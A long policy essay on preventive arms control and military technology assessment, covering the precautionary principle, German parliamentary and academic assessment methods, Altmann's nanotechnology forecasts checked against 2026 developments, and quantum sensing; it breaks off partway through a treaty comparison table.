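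The precautionary principle, which comes mainly from environmental policy, has several versions with very different consequences. The philosopher Steve Clarke distinguishes three in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013). The mildest, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The strong version, in the declaration of a 1994 conference on protecting the seas, is that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety justifies stopping.

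Clarke objects that the strong version, applied consistently, can rule out every option. Suppose a government is considering a new missile interceptor. Building it might start an arms race, leaving it to a rival might invite an attack, and a mutual ban might tempt the rival to cheat. Each option has a grave worst case, so the strong version forbids all of them. Its supporters could apply it only to dangers above some threshold, but if they set the threshold too high, it will miss dangers they care about, and if they set it too low, it will again forbid every option.

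People often overlook the risks of avoiding a danger because they consider one frightening option at a time. Clarke cites an estimate that about 350 additional people died on American roads in the last three months of 2001 because travellers avoided flying after the attacks of 11 September. That is more than the 266 people who died on board the four aircraft.

The milder versions of the precautionary principle are more useful. The Rio version supports acting on reasonable evidence before anyone has proof, which is all the premise about early knowledge requires. Shifting the burden of proof could work inside a country, where a parliament can make its defence ministry justify a project. It has little force between rival states, because neither has to prove its case to anyone.

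### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how the premises combine. It measures harm and benefit in the same units. Let *p* be the chance that the technology causes harm if nobody limits it, and *H* the size of that harm. An early limit has a chance *s* of succeeding, and a late limit has a chance *q*. Acting early gives up benefits worth *B*.

If the government acts now, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + *B*. If it waits, its expected loss is *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. Acting now is therefore better when

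*p*(*s* − *q*)*H* > *B*

Suppose that *s* is 0.8, *q* is 0.3, *H* is 100 and *B* is 4. If the chance of harm is 0.1, the left side is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, which is more than 4, so the government should act. If the chance is 0.05, the left side is 2.5 and the government should wait. The two choices are equally good at 0.08. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with *H* still 100.

| Assumption | *p* | *s* | *q* | *p*(*s* − *q*)*H* | *B* | Better choice |
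|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5 | 4 | Act now |
| Harm is less likely | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4 | Wait |
| Müller is right and early limits often fail | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | Wait |
| Better relations help late limits succeed | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | Wait |
| Harm is less likely, but the limit is narrow | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1 | Act now |

A serious danger may not justify early action if early limits have little chance of succeeding or later ones would work nearly as well. But a narrow limit can be worth having even when the harm it addresses is fairly unlikely.

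The answer depends on probabilities that nobody can measure well. Thomas Douglas, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid's book, gives a similar example of a scientist considering research on how an influenza virus could spread through the air between people. He supposes the work has a 50 per cent chance of producing a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000. On average it would save 2,500 lives and lose 5,000, so the scientist should not proceed. But if the chance of an attack were below 2.5 per cent, the same calculation would favour the research. The economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where reliable evidence supports the probabilities, and called the rest "uncertainty". Most early decisions about weapons involve a good deal of uncertainty in this sense.

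Douglas also questions whether one scale can capture everything of value. The formula treats a lost medical treatment and a higher chance of nuclear war as amounts of the same thing. It also leaves out who bears each, though the people who give up the benefit may not be the people the limit protects. Douglas still sees some use in the calculation, but he would treat the result as an imperfect indicator to weigh with other considerations.

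The formula also simplifies the timing. It assumes that a late limit sacrifices no benefits and takes effect before the harm occurs. It counts the full loss *B* for acting early even if the early limit fails. It also compares only two choices and gives no value to being able to change course after learning more. A government could instead propose a temporary limit with a review date, which would be closer to Collingridge's advice.

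The most important omission is probably the rival's behavior, since a single number, *s*, has to represent whether the rival will sign, whether it will comply and whether anyone would notice if it did not. A failed early limit could also do harm by leaving a country that complied behind a rival that cheated.

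## How a military technology assessment is carried out

A decision about an early limit depends on estimates, which in a military technology assessment usually come from a small team led by scientists. Few people do this work, and much of the explicit method comes from Germany.

### The offices and the physicists

The US Congress created the first parliamentary office for technology assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), by law in 1972. It began work in 1974 and closed in 1995, after a new Republican majority withdrew its funding. Most of its studies covered civilian matters, but it also had a programme on international security, and Altmann considers many of that programme's reports highly relevant.

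The German parliament, the Bundestag, set up its own technology assessment office, TAB, in 1990. It contracted the work to a research institute in Karlsruhe to draw on existing expertise and reduce the risk of party-political influence, according to its data handbook (Bundestag, 2025). Any parliamentary group or committee can request a study. A panel with one member from each group prepares the decisions about TAB's programme. It works by consensus, which protects the office from partisan use but in effect gives every party a veto. TAB rarely studies defence. The defence committee took the lead on one TAB report and advised on three others between 2010 and 2016, while the tourism committee led on four between 1991 and 2009.

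University physicists developed the most complete method. Altmann, in *Germany* (2002), traces their work to a 1984 fellowship programme of the Volkswagen Foundation, which from 1988 helped establish three research groups. IANUS, in Darmstadt, brought physicists together with biologists, economists and ethicists. A group in Bochum worked on sensors that could verify limits on tanks and aircraft by detecting their sound, ground vibration and magnetism. CENSIS, in Hamburg, worked on processing overhead images automatically. The Bochum and Hamburg groups also assessed military technologies. Cooperation among the three groups led to the founding of FONAS in 1996.

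The research minister who took office after the 1998 election restored federal funding for peace research, which the previous government had cut to zero. Five groups then collaborated on preventive arms control and published a common framework in 2001. Their projects lasted little more than a year, a short time to study technologies that may take decades to mature. The field later shrank. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH blames retirements, limited funding and poor career prospects, and reports that the German Foreign Office responded by paying for a large project on arms control and new technologies. IANUS merged into a broader research forum in 2018, according to PEASEC, a research group at the same university. In 2002 Altmann wrote that the field most needed a few professorships, and by 2026 he could report new ones in physics and computer science.

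### Four steps

Altmann divides an assessment into technical analysis, military analysis, judgement against a set of criteria, and the design of limits. The simplified example below, with invented numbers, shows how these steps fit together for microwave weapons, which IANUS studied for TAB in 1995. Suppose engineers are developing a device that disables electronics with a powerful microwave pulse.

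The technical analysis covers the properties of the technology, how its effect travels and what it does to a target. A microwave beam, for example, spreads to a width of roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the diameter of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a beam from an antenna 1 metre across is about 100 metres wide at a distance of 1 kilometre. A pulse of 1 gigawatt, spread over that circle, delivers about 127 kilowatts per square metre. At 10 kilometres the beam is ten times as wide and the intensity falls to a hundredth, slightly more than full sunlight.

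An outsider can do this calculation before anyone has built the weapon, and the result applies even to secret programmes. It is harder to find out what intensity would make a radio or a computer fail, because that intensity depends on shielding and the experiments needed to determine it may be classified. Forecasting is also difficult, and Bielefeld and Eurich (2005) point out in *Science Roadmapping für Rüstungstechnologie-Folgenabschätzung und präventive Rüstungskontrolle* that assessors need a suitable method for predicting technologies still in research and development.

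In the military analysis, the team works out the likely targets, unusual ways of using the weapon and the possible collateral damage. Here the obvious targets are radars and command vehicles. Because the beam's intensity drops quickly with distance, an air force might put the device on a drone and fly it close to the target. A 100-metre-wide beam aimed at a radar could also disable equipment in a hospital next door.

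Petermann, Socher and Wennrich (1997), in *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle bei Neuen Technologien*, the book edition of TAB's 1996 report, argue that an assessment should cover political and military aims as well as the device itself. Politicians may want short wars in which few of their own soldiers die, and the armed forces turn such wishes into technical requirements. An assessor who knows what the armed forces want can better guess which of several possible designs they will choose.

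The team then judges the results against the criteria. If the technology does badly on at least one of them, the team considers possible limits, how to verify them and how much civilian activity they would have to cover. For example, a ban on all powerful microwave sources would affect airport radars and particle accelerators. A ban on mobile sources above a certain pulse power would spare most of these, and inspectors could verify it by measuring the power supply and the antenna. But a truck carrying such a source is easy to hide, so the limit might also have to cover tests, which other states are more likely to detect. Petermann and colleagues likewise prefer thresholds and qualitative restrictions, and regard bans on whole technologies as a last resort.

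### Ten criteria

Altmann takes the criteria from a 2001 article by Götz Neuneck and Christian Mölling, who arranged them in three groups. The table phrases each criterion as a question and matches it to the closest of the six "dimensions" in TAB's 1996 report.

| Group | Criterion | Question for the assessor | TAB dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms control and law | Treaties | Would the technology undermine an existing or planned arms control treaty, or offer a way around it? | Treaties and confidence-building |
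| | Humanitarian law | Would its use harm civilians indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering? | Humanitarian law |
| | Weapons of mass destruction | Could it help anyone make or improve nuclear, chemical or biological weapons? | None |
| Stability | Military stability | Would it shorten warning times or reward whoever strikes first? | Stability |
| | Arms race | Would rivals feel compelled to match or counter it? | New qualitative arms race |
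| | Proliferation | Would the technology, its materials or the knowledge behind it spread? | Proliferation |
| People, environment and society | People | Could it injure people in peacetime, through accidents or crime? | None |
| | Environment | Would it damage the environment or hinder sustainable development? | None |
| | Society and politics | Could it harm the development of social and political systems? | None |
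| | Infrastructure | Could it endanger the services society depends on, such as electricity and communications? | None |

A microwave weapon would rate poorly on stability if it could blind an early-warning radar just before an attack, and on humanitarian law because it could disable a hospital's electronics. It would also endanger infrastructure if criminals could buy one.

The two lists agree on five points. TAB's list has no separate heading for weapons of mass destruction, but Petermann and colleagues discuss them under humanitarian law and proliferation. The larger difference is the third group in the physicists' framework, which includes harm in peacetime and brings the framework closer to civilian technology assessment. Petermann and colleagues deliberately kept to the viewpoint of arms control and expected politicians to weigh their six dimensions against security, research and economic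 policy.

TAB's sixth dimension, dual use, has no counterpart among the ten. It makes control harder, whereas the other five dimensions describe dangers. Altmann deals with dual use at the stage of designing limits, where it seems to belong.

The criteria also depend on the political situation at the time. In the 1990s, Petermann and colleagues thought that the stability criterion had largely lost its old function in Europe, where two blocs no longer faced each other, and would need a new definition. They kept it for regions with open rivalries, and Europe has again been such a region since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

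### What TAB proposed to parliament

The Bundestag's subcommittee on disarmament and arms control suggested the TAB study, and work began in the spring of 1993. After a workshop and a set of short papers, TAB told the members of parliament overseeing the project that a full study was feasible within certain methodological and political limits. The main phase started in August 1994. TAB commissioned papers from seven institutes, ranging from peace research institutes to a Fraunhofer institute that analyses technological trends. The advisory board included a retired general, a research manager from Daimler-Benz, a physicist and Egon Bahr, who helped shape West Germany's détente with the East.

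Petermann and colleagues state that the resulting options "are not recommendations", only a summary of ideas from the commissioned papers and the research literature. They wanted to build on existing procedures and avoid new bureaucracies. The most practical option concerned the defence ministry, which already reviewed each equipment project at the end of every phase, looking at improved performance, feasibility and the consequences of not doing the work. This option would have added a technology assessment at the earliest phase and a chapter on arms control in the final report. American procedures already included a similar check.

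Petermann and colleagues considered routine screening of civilian research neither sensible nor practicable. Committees could instead ask the research ministry to assess the few projects that might affect an arms control agreement. The Foreign Office would compile the results and report to parliament.

Other options addressed parliament's lack of information. The details of military research spending were in secret explanatory sheets that only members of the budget and defence committees could read, and they received them just before the end of the summer recess at the earliest. In the United States, any citizen, and even a foreign diplomat, could consult the corresponding "justification books". The budget committee also sometimes decided on a project before the defence committee had given its opinion. Bahr proposed a new parliamentary commission, with scientific advisers, that would discuss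 or approve every defence research and procurement project worth more than 20 million marks.

Petermann and colleagues suggested that international measures start with openness between states. European states already notified one another of new weapon systems a year ahead, and Harald Müller proposed extending this to two years and later to three or more. The most ambitious option was a United Nations register of government-funded weapons research. A group of experts would examine the entries for possible dangers, and governments would consult one another about discrepancies. States that submitted false reports would face exclusion. The register could eventually have helped states choose which technologies to limit first and, if they agreed, decide which research to permit and which to forbid.

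The Bundestag printed the study as an official paper in December 1996. Little seems to have followed directly, and the register and Bahr's commission apparently remained proposals. The United Nations keeps a register of conventional arms, but it mainly records imports and exports, which happen long after the research is finished.

In *Forschung zu computergestützter Kriegsführung bewerten*, Ruhmann (2017) writes on behalf of FIfF, an association of computer scientists that wrote one of the seven commissioned papers. He recalls that all parties in the subcommittee supported the original request, but concedes that politicians could not apply the researchers' answers directly. He also saw little sign that parliament would take the initiative again on arms control in cyberspace.

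Parliament still gave military technology some attention. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2012) records that in October 2012 the defence committee considered a later TAB study of unmanned military systems, together with a Green motion to review the purchase of such systems. TAB has since studied autonomous weapons and begun a project on military uses of quantum technology.

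One of Altmann's minor options was a foundation to fund peace research projects, and the new German Foundation for Peace Research began doing this in 2002. The change of government in 1998 probably explains this better than the TAB study does.

### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires one kind of assessment. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty therefore begins at the study stage.

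In a typical review, military lawyers first check whether a treaty already bans the weapon. They then ask whether it would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers could aim it at a military target and confine its effects, and whether it would cause severe and lasting environmental damage. Engineers and doctors supply the evidence. The lawyers may approve the weapon, reject it or restrict how soldiers may use it.

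More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but few are known to conduct the weapons reviews required by Article 36. Counts from the 2010s usually found fewer than twenty. These include the United States, which has conducted reviews since 1974 but has never joined the protocol. The true number may be higher, because Article 36 does not require states to publish their results or disclose that they have a review procedure. It also lets each state decide how to organise the review.

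Altmann expected the duty of legal review to make states cautious about new conventional weapons, but he still wanted other countries to watch, because governments may disagree about what the law allows. Even a conscientious review covers little more than one of the ten criteria.

### Civilian methods that shape a technology early

Some civilian assessors try to influence a technology while its designers are still making choices. In constructive technology assessment, which developed in the Netherlands in the 1980s, they bring developers together with future users, regulators and critics. In a Dutch nanotechnology programme of the 2000s, for example, analysts wrote scenarios of how a device might fare and discussed them with scientists, companies and outside groups at workshops. This let developers hear objections while the design was still easy to change.

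In real-time technology assessment, which David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed in 2002, social scientists work alongside researchers throughout a research programme. They follow publications and patents to see where the field is going, compare it with earlier technologies, survey public opinion and report back to the researchers. A centre for nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University applied this approach from 2005. Some of its associates spent weeks in laboratories asking scientists why they made their everyday decisions.

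In prospective technology assessment, an approach developed by Liebert and Schmidt, assessors read research programmes and proposals to find out what the scientists and their funders hope to achieve, whether the promised benefits are realistic, what else the work might make possible and whether another line of research could meet the same need. This approach has the closest links to military technology assessment, since Liebert was a member of IANUS.

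All three approaches treat a technology as the outcome of people's decisions, as Petermann and colleagues do with weapons projects. The approaches are hard to apply to weapons because they rely on conversation. A defence laboratory is unlikely to admit critics to a design meeting, and the people with the most at stake may live in the country the weapon is aimed at. The nearest equivalent in TAB's options was a seminar for the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, where governments would have explained their interests in preventive arms control.

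### Conflicting criteria and secrecy

The ten criteria can conflict. Altmann noted in his nanotechnology study that more precise weapons could do the same job with a smaller explosion and so spare civilians, which is an advantage under humanitarian law. But precision also makes a surprise attack more promising, which counts against the weapons under stability. His rule that preventing war comes first would decide this case against the weapon if the effect on stability is large enough to matter. Assessors still have to judge the size of that effect, and Altmann admits that some arbitrariness in assigning positive, neutral or negative marks is unavoidable.

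The rule that one bad mark is enough to start work on limits also covers a great many technologies. If a technology had an independent one-in-five chance of failing each of the ten criteria, the chance of failing at least one would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. In practice, some criteria hardly distinguish between technologies. Altmann found a motive for an arms race in practically every military use of nanotechnology, and a risk of proliferation in all of them. The rule does little harm as long as a bad mark only leads to further study. But it does not show which of twenty worrying technologies a government should negotiate about first, so assessors also need to estimate how serious each danger is.

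Petermann and colleagues leave it to politicians to weigh the dimensions against each other. They describe the dimensions as a way of organising an argument in which everyone involved has to explain how much weight they give each point and why. That is reasonable in a democracy, where physicists have no mandate from voters to decide defence policy. It also means that a defence minister and a disarmament campaigner can accept the same analysis and reach opposite conclusions.

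Official secrecy and companies' trade secrets limit what the analyst knows. Scientists with security clearance can see test results but may not be free to publish their conclusions, while independent scientists can publish but have to work from physics, budgets and official disclosures. Independent scientists can often calculate an upper limit on a weapon's performance, as with the microwave beam, but may not know how close a laboratory has come to it or what the military intends to do with the result.

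The gaps also differ between countries, which can bias a comparison. Müller pointed out to TAB that some states documented their weapons research clearly in the defence budget, while Russia and, increasingly, China conducted theirs under other ministries with harmless names. He gave the example of the ministry of "medium machine building", which had run the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons programme. He did not think the problem was insurmountable.

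## What early assessments foresaw and missed

Assessments based on public documents, years before a weapon exists, can easily be wrong. Altmann's 2005 study of military nanotechnology is a good test of their accuracy because he gave rough dates for his forecasts, and most of those dates have passed.

### The nanotechnology study

Nanotechnology deals with structures between 0.1 and 100 nanometres in size; a human hair is at least 50,000 nanometres thick. To find out what armed forces wanted from it, Altmann read the 423-page budget request of DARPA, the American defence department's research agency. Of its 313 programmes, he judged that 36 dealt with nanotechnology proper and about 50 with related fields such as robotics. He called this sorting superficial. His figures for other countries were partly guesswork, since he assumed that nanotechnology took about the same small share of military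 research in Russia and China as in Britain and France. He concluded that the United States was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined.

He then listed possible applications, estimated when each might enter service, and applied the ten criteria. Nearly all the applications did badly on arms races and proliferation, so he distinguished between them mostly by the other criteria.

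He worried most about the effects of armed uncrewed vehicles and very small robots on stability. Two such forces facing each other at close range would have to react within moments, and either might mistake an accident for an attack. Small satellites could ram the satellites that warn of missile launches.

On treaties and law, he noted that guns without metal would defeat the detectors that inspectors rely on, and that a mobile robot could lie in wait like a landmine without meeting the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of one. He expected that for at least a decade no machine would be able to reliably recognise when a soldier was trying to surrender. New chemical or biological agents, perhaps tailored to particular organs or genetic patterns, would violate existing conventions.

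He feared that in peacetime criminals would get hold of small missiles and robots, scattered sensors would erode privacy, and enhanced soldiers would pre-empt the public debate on body modification. He found fewer environmental dangers, mainly from new materials, explosives and weapons of mass destruction.

He recommended limits in seven areas, most of them starting at the development stage.

| Area | Main limits recommended | Expected arrival |
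|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 cm | 2010–2015 |
| Conventional weapons | Ban on guns and ammunition without metal, and on missiles smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 m | 2010–2015 |
| Body manipulation | Ten-year moratorium on non-medical implants and other changes to the body | 2010–2025, uncertain |
| Armed vehicles without crews | Ban on reusable ones or, failing that, a human decision before any weapon is fired | 2010–2025 |
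| Small robots | Ban on most mobile machines smaller than 0.2 to 0.5 m, including civilian ones | 2010–2025 |
| Small satellites | Ban on all space weapons, with notification and inspection of small satellites and launchers | 2010–2025 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep the existing bans and clarify that they cover artificial agents | 2010 onwards |

### Small robots, from physics to inspection

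Altmann's proposed treaty rule on small robots grew out of a laboratory trend. In his technical analysis, he expected nanotechnology to shrink sensors, motors and power supplies until a robot could in principle be smaller than a millimetre. Some small robots might be living insects or rats with electronics attached. He warned that such machines might lack range, power and payload. Payload is a severe constraint because a robot built at one-tenth the length has only about a thousandth of the volume and can carry roughly a thousandth of the explosive.

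A tiny robot would therefore have to attack something delicate. In the military analysis, Altmann imagined robots that crossed a border before a war and waited inside a command post or beside a radar, ready to damage the target or guide a missile to it. One might inject a drug into a sleeping person. A government that found such a robot during a crisis could hardly tell whether it was there to spy or to attack.

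Small robots did badly on eight of the ten criteria, all except weapons of mass destruction and the environment. Altmann based his limit only on mobility and size, because an inspector cannot easily see whether a robot is armed or autonomous. He set the size threshold below one metre so that states could keep their existing torpedoes, cruise missiles and drones.

Altmann's proposal to restrict small robots allowed exceptions for exploring other planets and collapsed buildings, inspecting narrow pipes and performing surgery. He thought larger machines could do nearly all the other useful civilian work. He also wanted limits on toy and amateur robots, and did not expect the toy industry to resist much. Inspectors would visit military sites, factories and laboratories, carrying microscopes in case the robots became very small. In biological laboratories, they would also look for modified insects.

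### The forecasts compared with 2026

Altmann was right that small armed robots would matter. Russia and Ukraine have used explosive-laden quadcopters in enormous numbers, and Ukraine alone acquired more than a million small drones in 2024. A pilot usually steers by video, but on some models the pilot picks the target and software guides the last few hundred metres. Dozens of countries have also acquired larger armed drones since 2005, when Altmann noted that his proposed ban would require the United States to remove the missiles from its Predators.

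Altmann had left open where between 20 and 50 centimetres to set the size below which machines would be banned. The usual attack quadcopter measures roughly 30 to 45 centimetres between diagonally opposite motors, so a 50-centimetre threshold would have covered most of them, while a 20-centimetre threshold would have covered almost none.

Altmann was mostly wrong about where these weapons would come from. He expected military research to lead, and thought a civilian market for small robots might follow once heavy military spending had brought costs down. Instead, the quadcopter came from hobby aircraft and from the cheap cameras, motion sensors and batteries that the phone industry made in bulk. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, before most armies had anything similar. Altmann had mentioned toy robots as a field where civilian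 research might lead, but he did not base his proposed limits on that possibility.

This mistake also weakens the case for the ban. Altmann treated the lost benefits, *B* in the earlier formula for deciding when to act, as small. They turned out to be large, since photographers, surveyors and rescue teams now routinely use drones smaller than half a metre. His sensor ban has the same problem. He saw little civilian need for self-contained sensors under a few centimetres, but the ban would arguably have covered smartwatches and fitness rings. He did allow for exceptions, but they would have had to include some very common consumer goods.

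Guns with almost no metal also came from a different technology than Altmann expected. He expected them to use nanofibre composites, but in 2013 an American group published plans for a 3D-printed plastic pistol, which still needed ordinary metal cartridges. The United States had in 1988 banned guns that metal detectors cannot find, so a national limit of the kind he wanted already existed.

How far this was a failure of foresight depends partly on the definition of "nanotechnology". Modern chips have features well under 100 nanometres, so some of a quadcopter's parts count as nanotechnology under Altmann's definition. He also wrote that the dangers of armed robots were mostly independent of nanotechnology, apart from the computing power it would provide. That was a good judgement, but it was easier to be right with a definition that included all advanced electronics.

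His forecast for small satellites was about half right. Since 2014, the American company Planet has photographed the Earth with swarms of satellites about the size of a shoebox, and small commercial rockets can launch such satellites. No state is known to have used a small satellite to destroy another state's satellite.

Several of the forecasts have not come true, as far as is publicly known. Armies do not scatter sensors the size of dust grains over battlefields, and nobody is known to have used an insect-sized robot as a weapon. A few paralysed patients control computers through brain implants, but no army is known to implant them in healthy soldiers. A ten-year moratorium, if agreed in 2005, would have expired before there was much for it to stop, although Altmann allowed for an extension and described the timing as unclear. No chemical or biological weapon based on nanotechnology has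 come to light. States adopted none of Altmann's proposed new bans, so the bans cannot explain why these weapons are absent. Technical difficulty and weak demand seem more likely explanations.

On a generous count, three of the seven areas (small robots, armed vehicles without crews and small satellites) produced roughly what Altmann expected. In a fourth, the expected development partly came about by another route, and in the other three it has not happened. Another reader might sort the areas differently, and anyone sorting them now does so with hindsight. Even if the seven were independent trials, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 82 per cent. Still, the study identified a major danger well before most armies faced it, which is some evidence that early assessment can work.

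### A larger set of forecasts

Kott and Perconti (2018) collected a bigger sample for *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, taking 81 predictions about land warfare around 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an American intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists each scored the predictions they felt qualified to judge, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as having arrived if it had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country.

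The average score was 0.76. The 38 predictions about sensing, computing, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti consider the difference statistically strong. The weakest category was weapons that hit visible targets, at 0.50, partly because four of its nine predictions form two contradictory pairs. For example, one forecaster expected electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while another expected none on aircraft or on the ground.

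These results are encouraging for early assessment, though less so than they look. The scores measure whether a technology became available, not whether forecasters understood its effect on stability. They also leave out technologies that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti call a profound limitation. Such technologies are especially important to a government trying to prevent dangerous weapons.

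Timing also matters, because a preventive limit has to come before the weapon. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead, which found that only 14 per cent of the predicted events happened close to the predicted date. The two studies covered different technologies, but the earlier study's stricter test probably explains part of the gap between their results.

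### Surveys and roadmaps

Asking more people is one way to offset the blind spots of individual forecasters. In autumn 2021, researchers at IFSH in Hamburg surveyed 30 experts on 12 military uses of new technology. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) describes the survey. Each expert covered at least five technologies, rating the technological readiness of the United States, Russia and China in 2021, 2030 and 2040 and scoring possible good and bad effects from 0 to 5. There were 54 questions per technology, some of which required written answers. The questions on stability covered only US-Russian and US-Chinese nuclear relations.

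The experts expected all 12 technologies to be usable on the battlefield in all three countries by 2040. The table shows whether they expected each one, on balance, to strengthen or weaken three things.

| Technology | Arms race stability | Crisis stability | Humanitarian principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken |
| Anti-satellite, hypersonic and directed-energy weapons | Weaken | Weaken | Weaken |
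| AI for command and intelligence | Strengthen | Strengthen | Weaken |
| Quantum technology for command and intelligence | Weaken | Strengthen | Strengthen |
| Quantum technology for protecting and attacking computer systems | Weaken | Strengthen | Weaken |
| Physical and cognitive enhancement, and synthetic biology | Weaken | Strengthen | Weaken |

Anti-satellite weapons had the worst overall result. Synthetic biology had by far the worst score on humanitarian principles, because a contagious agent cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. Its favourable result on crisis stability is odd. It may have scored well because most of the questions were about nuclear command systems, information and time to decide, which have little to do with a new pathogen.

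Favaro and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to group technologies with similar scores. The group that most worried the experts consisted of anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons and AI for information warfare. These have little in common technically, but governments may face several of them in the same crisis, which is a reason to assess technologies together. However, the algorithm sorted only 12 technologies, using 48 scores for each, and Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the number of groups by trial and error.

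Favaro and colleagues recruited the 30 experts through their own professional networks, and all were based in Western Europe or North America. Some of the effects the experts counted as stabilising amounted to a stronger American military. The researchers also suspect that the 2040 end date may have encouraged people to expect everything to be ready by then. For almost all the technologies, the experts disagreed more about readiness in 2021 than in the future. Their closer agreement about the future is probably weak evidence of foresight, because the readiness scale stops at nine, and people who expect a technology to mature will all score it near the top.

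The survey report also misstates one of Kott and Perconti's findings. They found that forecasts are less accurate for technologies with physical effects, but the report states the opposite. Their actual finding gives more reason to trust the survey's forecasts for AI and sensing than its forecasts for missiles and lasers, though nobody can check the 2030 forecasts yet.

In 2005, Bielefeld and Eurich proposed a different remedy, science roadmapping. Earlier assessors had mostly worked through lists of guiding questions. Roadmappers start with a possible weapon, compare it with current research, and map the routes from that research to the weapon. For each route, the map shows what scientists still have to discover, what obstacles they face, how much time and money they need, and which neighbouring fields might help. Roadmappers gather this information from interviews and workshops with researchers,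 and can then mark where a limit might block a dangerous route.

Assessors drawing up a roadmap for a small attack drone would have listed a light battery, a camera, a stabilising sensor and a cheap radio, and asked who was likely to make each. In 2005 that might have led them to the phone industry, although this is easy to say in hindsight.

Bielefeld and Eurich chose neuroscience as their test case. The possible uses included weapons controlled by brain signals, animals steered through electrodes, drugs to manage soldiers' sleep, and brain scans as lie detectors. They recognised that scientists bound by secrecy could not take part, but thought civilian researchers would know enough, because nearly all the critical work also had medical uses and many DARPA contractors still published their results.

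A more troubling objection is that a detailed map could help someone build the weapon. Bielefeld and Eurich thought this risk was small for neuroscience, because many groups were already studying the same questions and defence ministries would think of the applications themselves. That answer is reasonable for a field with many researchers, but much weaker where few people have thought of a dangerous idea and the remaining steps are easy.

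### Quantum technologies

Quantum technologies now pose the same problem. They control individual atoms, electrons or particles of light, and have three main branches. Quantum computers might eventually break widely used encryption, quantum communication could make eavesdropping detectable, and quantum sensors measure time, gravity and magnetic fields very precisely. *Military and Security Dimensions of Quantum Technologies*, a SIPRI primer (Krelina 2025), finds that sensors are closest to military use and warns that hype has distorted much of the public discussion.

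Three navigation trials reported in August and September 2026 support that ranking. *Q-CTRL demonstrates GPS-free quantum gravimetric navigation* (Australian Defence Magazine, 2026) reports that the company Q-CTRL steered a ship without GPS by measuring gravity. *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon innovation unit and Honeywell tested a magnetic navigation system on a passenger-type jet flying between the Seattle area and southern Alaska. *Quantum compass takes flight on Northrop's Lumberjack drone* (Szondy, 2026) describes a flight with another magnetic system on a 36-kilogram military drone.

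Magnetic navigation works because rocks make the Earth's magnetic field slightly stronger or weaker from place to place. An aircraft measures these variations and compares them with a stored map. This method needs no satellite signal, so jamming GPS does not stop it, but other forms of interference might. Cyberagentur's *Navigation without satellites* (2026) announced a German research programme to find out how vulnerable quantum navigation is to electronic warfare.

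An assessor would have trouble giving this technology a single rating. It could guide an airliner safely through a region where someone is jamming GPS, or guide a drone to its target there. Sensors that could find submarines would be more dangerous, because missiles at sea deter a first strike on land-based silos. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so even without natural magnetic noise, a sensor a thousand times more sensitive could detect it only about ten times farther away.

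The Hamburg experts expected quantum technology for command and intelligence to strengthen crisis stability, because leaders would have more and better information. That is plausible for early warning but less so for locating a rival's submarines, so a useful assessment would have to look at individual sensors and their uses.

Krelina found no institution dedicated to assessing what quantum technology means for peace and security, though some parliaments have asked for studies. In May 2026, a few months before the three trials became public, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' technology assessment institute advised the Austrian parliament that this would be a good time for a broad public debate on quantum sensors, since they are further advanced than quantum computers or quantum communication (ÖAW-ITA 2026).

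In September 2024, TAB began a study of the military use of quantum technologies, prompted by the German Bundestag's defence committee. TAB's *Military use of quantum technologies* sets out a plan to assess how mature each technology is, what new military abilities it offers and how these might affect international relations. TAB will discuss preventive arms control "if necessary". The final report will draw on TAB's own research and an outside expert opinion. EPTA's *Military use of quantum technologies*, an entry in the database of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment offices, lists September 2026 as the project's end date, but no final report appears to be public yet.

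## Where treaties take hold and how compliance is checked

States have restricted some weapons at an early stage, mostly weapons of mass destruction. Petermann and colleagues reviewed the treaties up to 1996 and concluded that governments can steer military research and development, though they had done so only in isolated cases.

### Eight treaties compared

The table lists eight treaties by the earliest stage each one forbids. Only the conventions on biological and chemical weapons apply as early as development.

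| Treaty | Earliest stage forbidden | What it leaves open | How parties check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Development | Research, and work for protective or other peaceful purposes | No inspectors; a state can complain to the UN Security Council |
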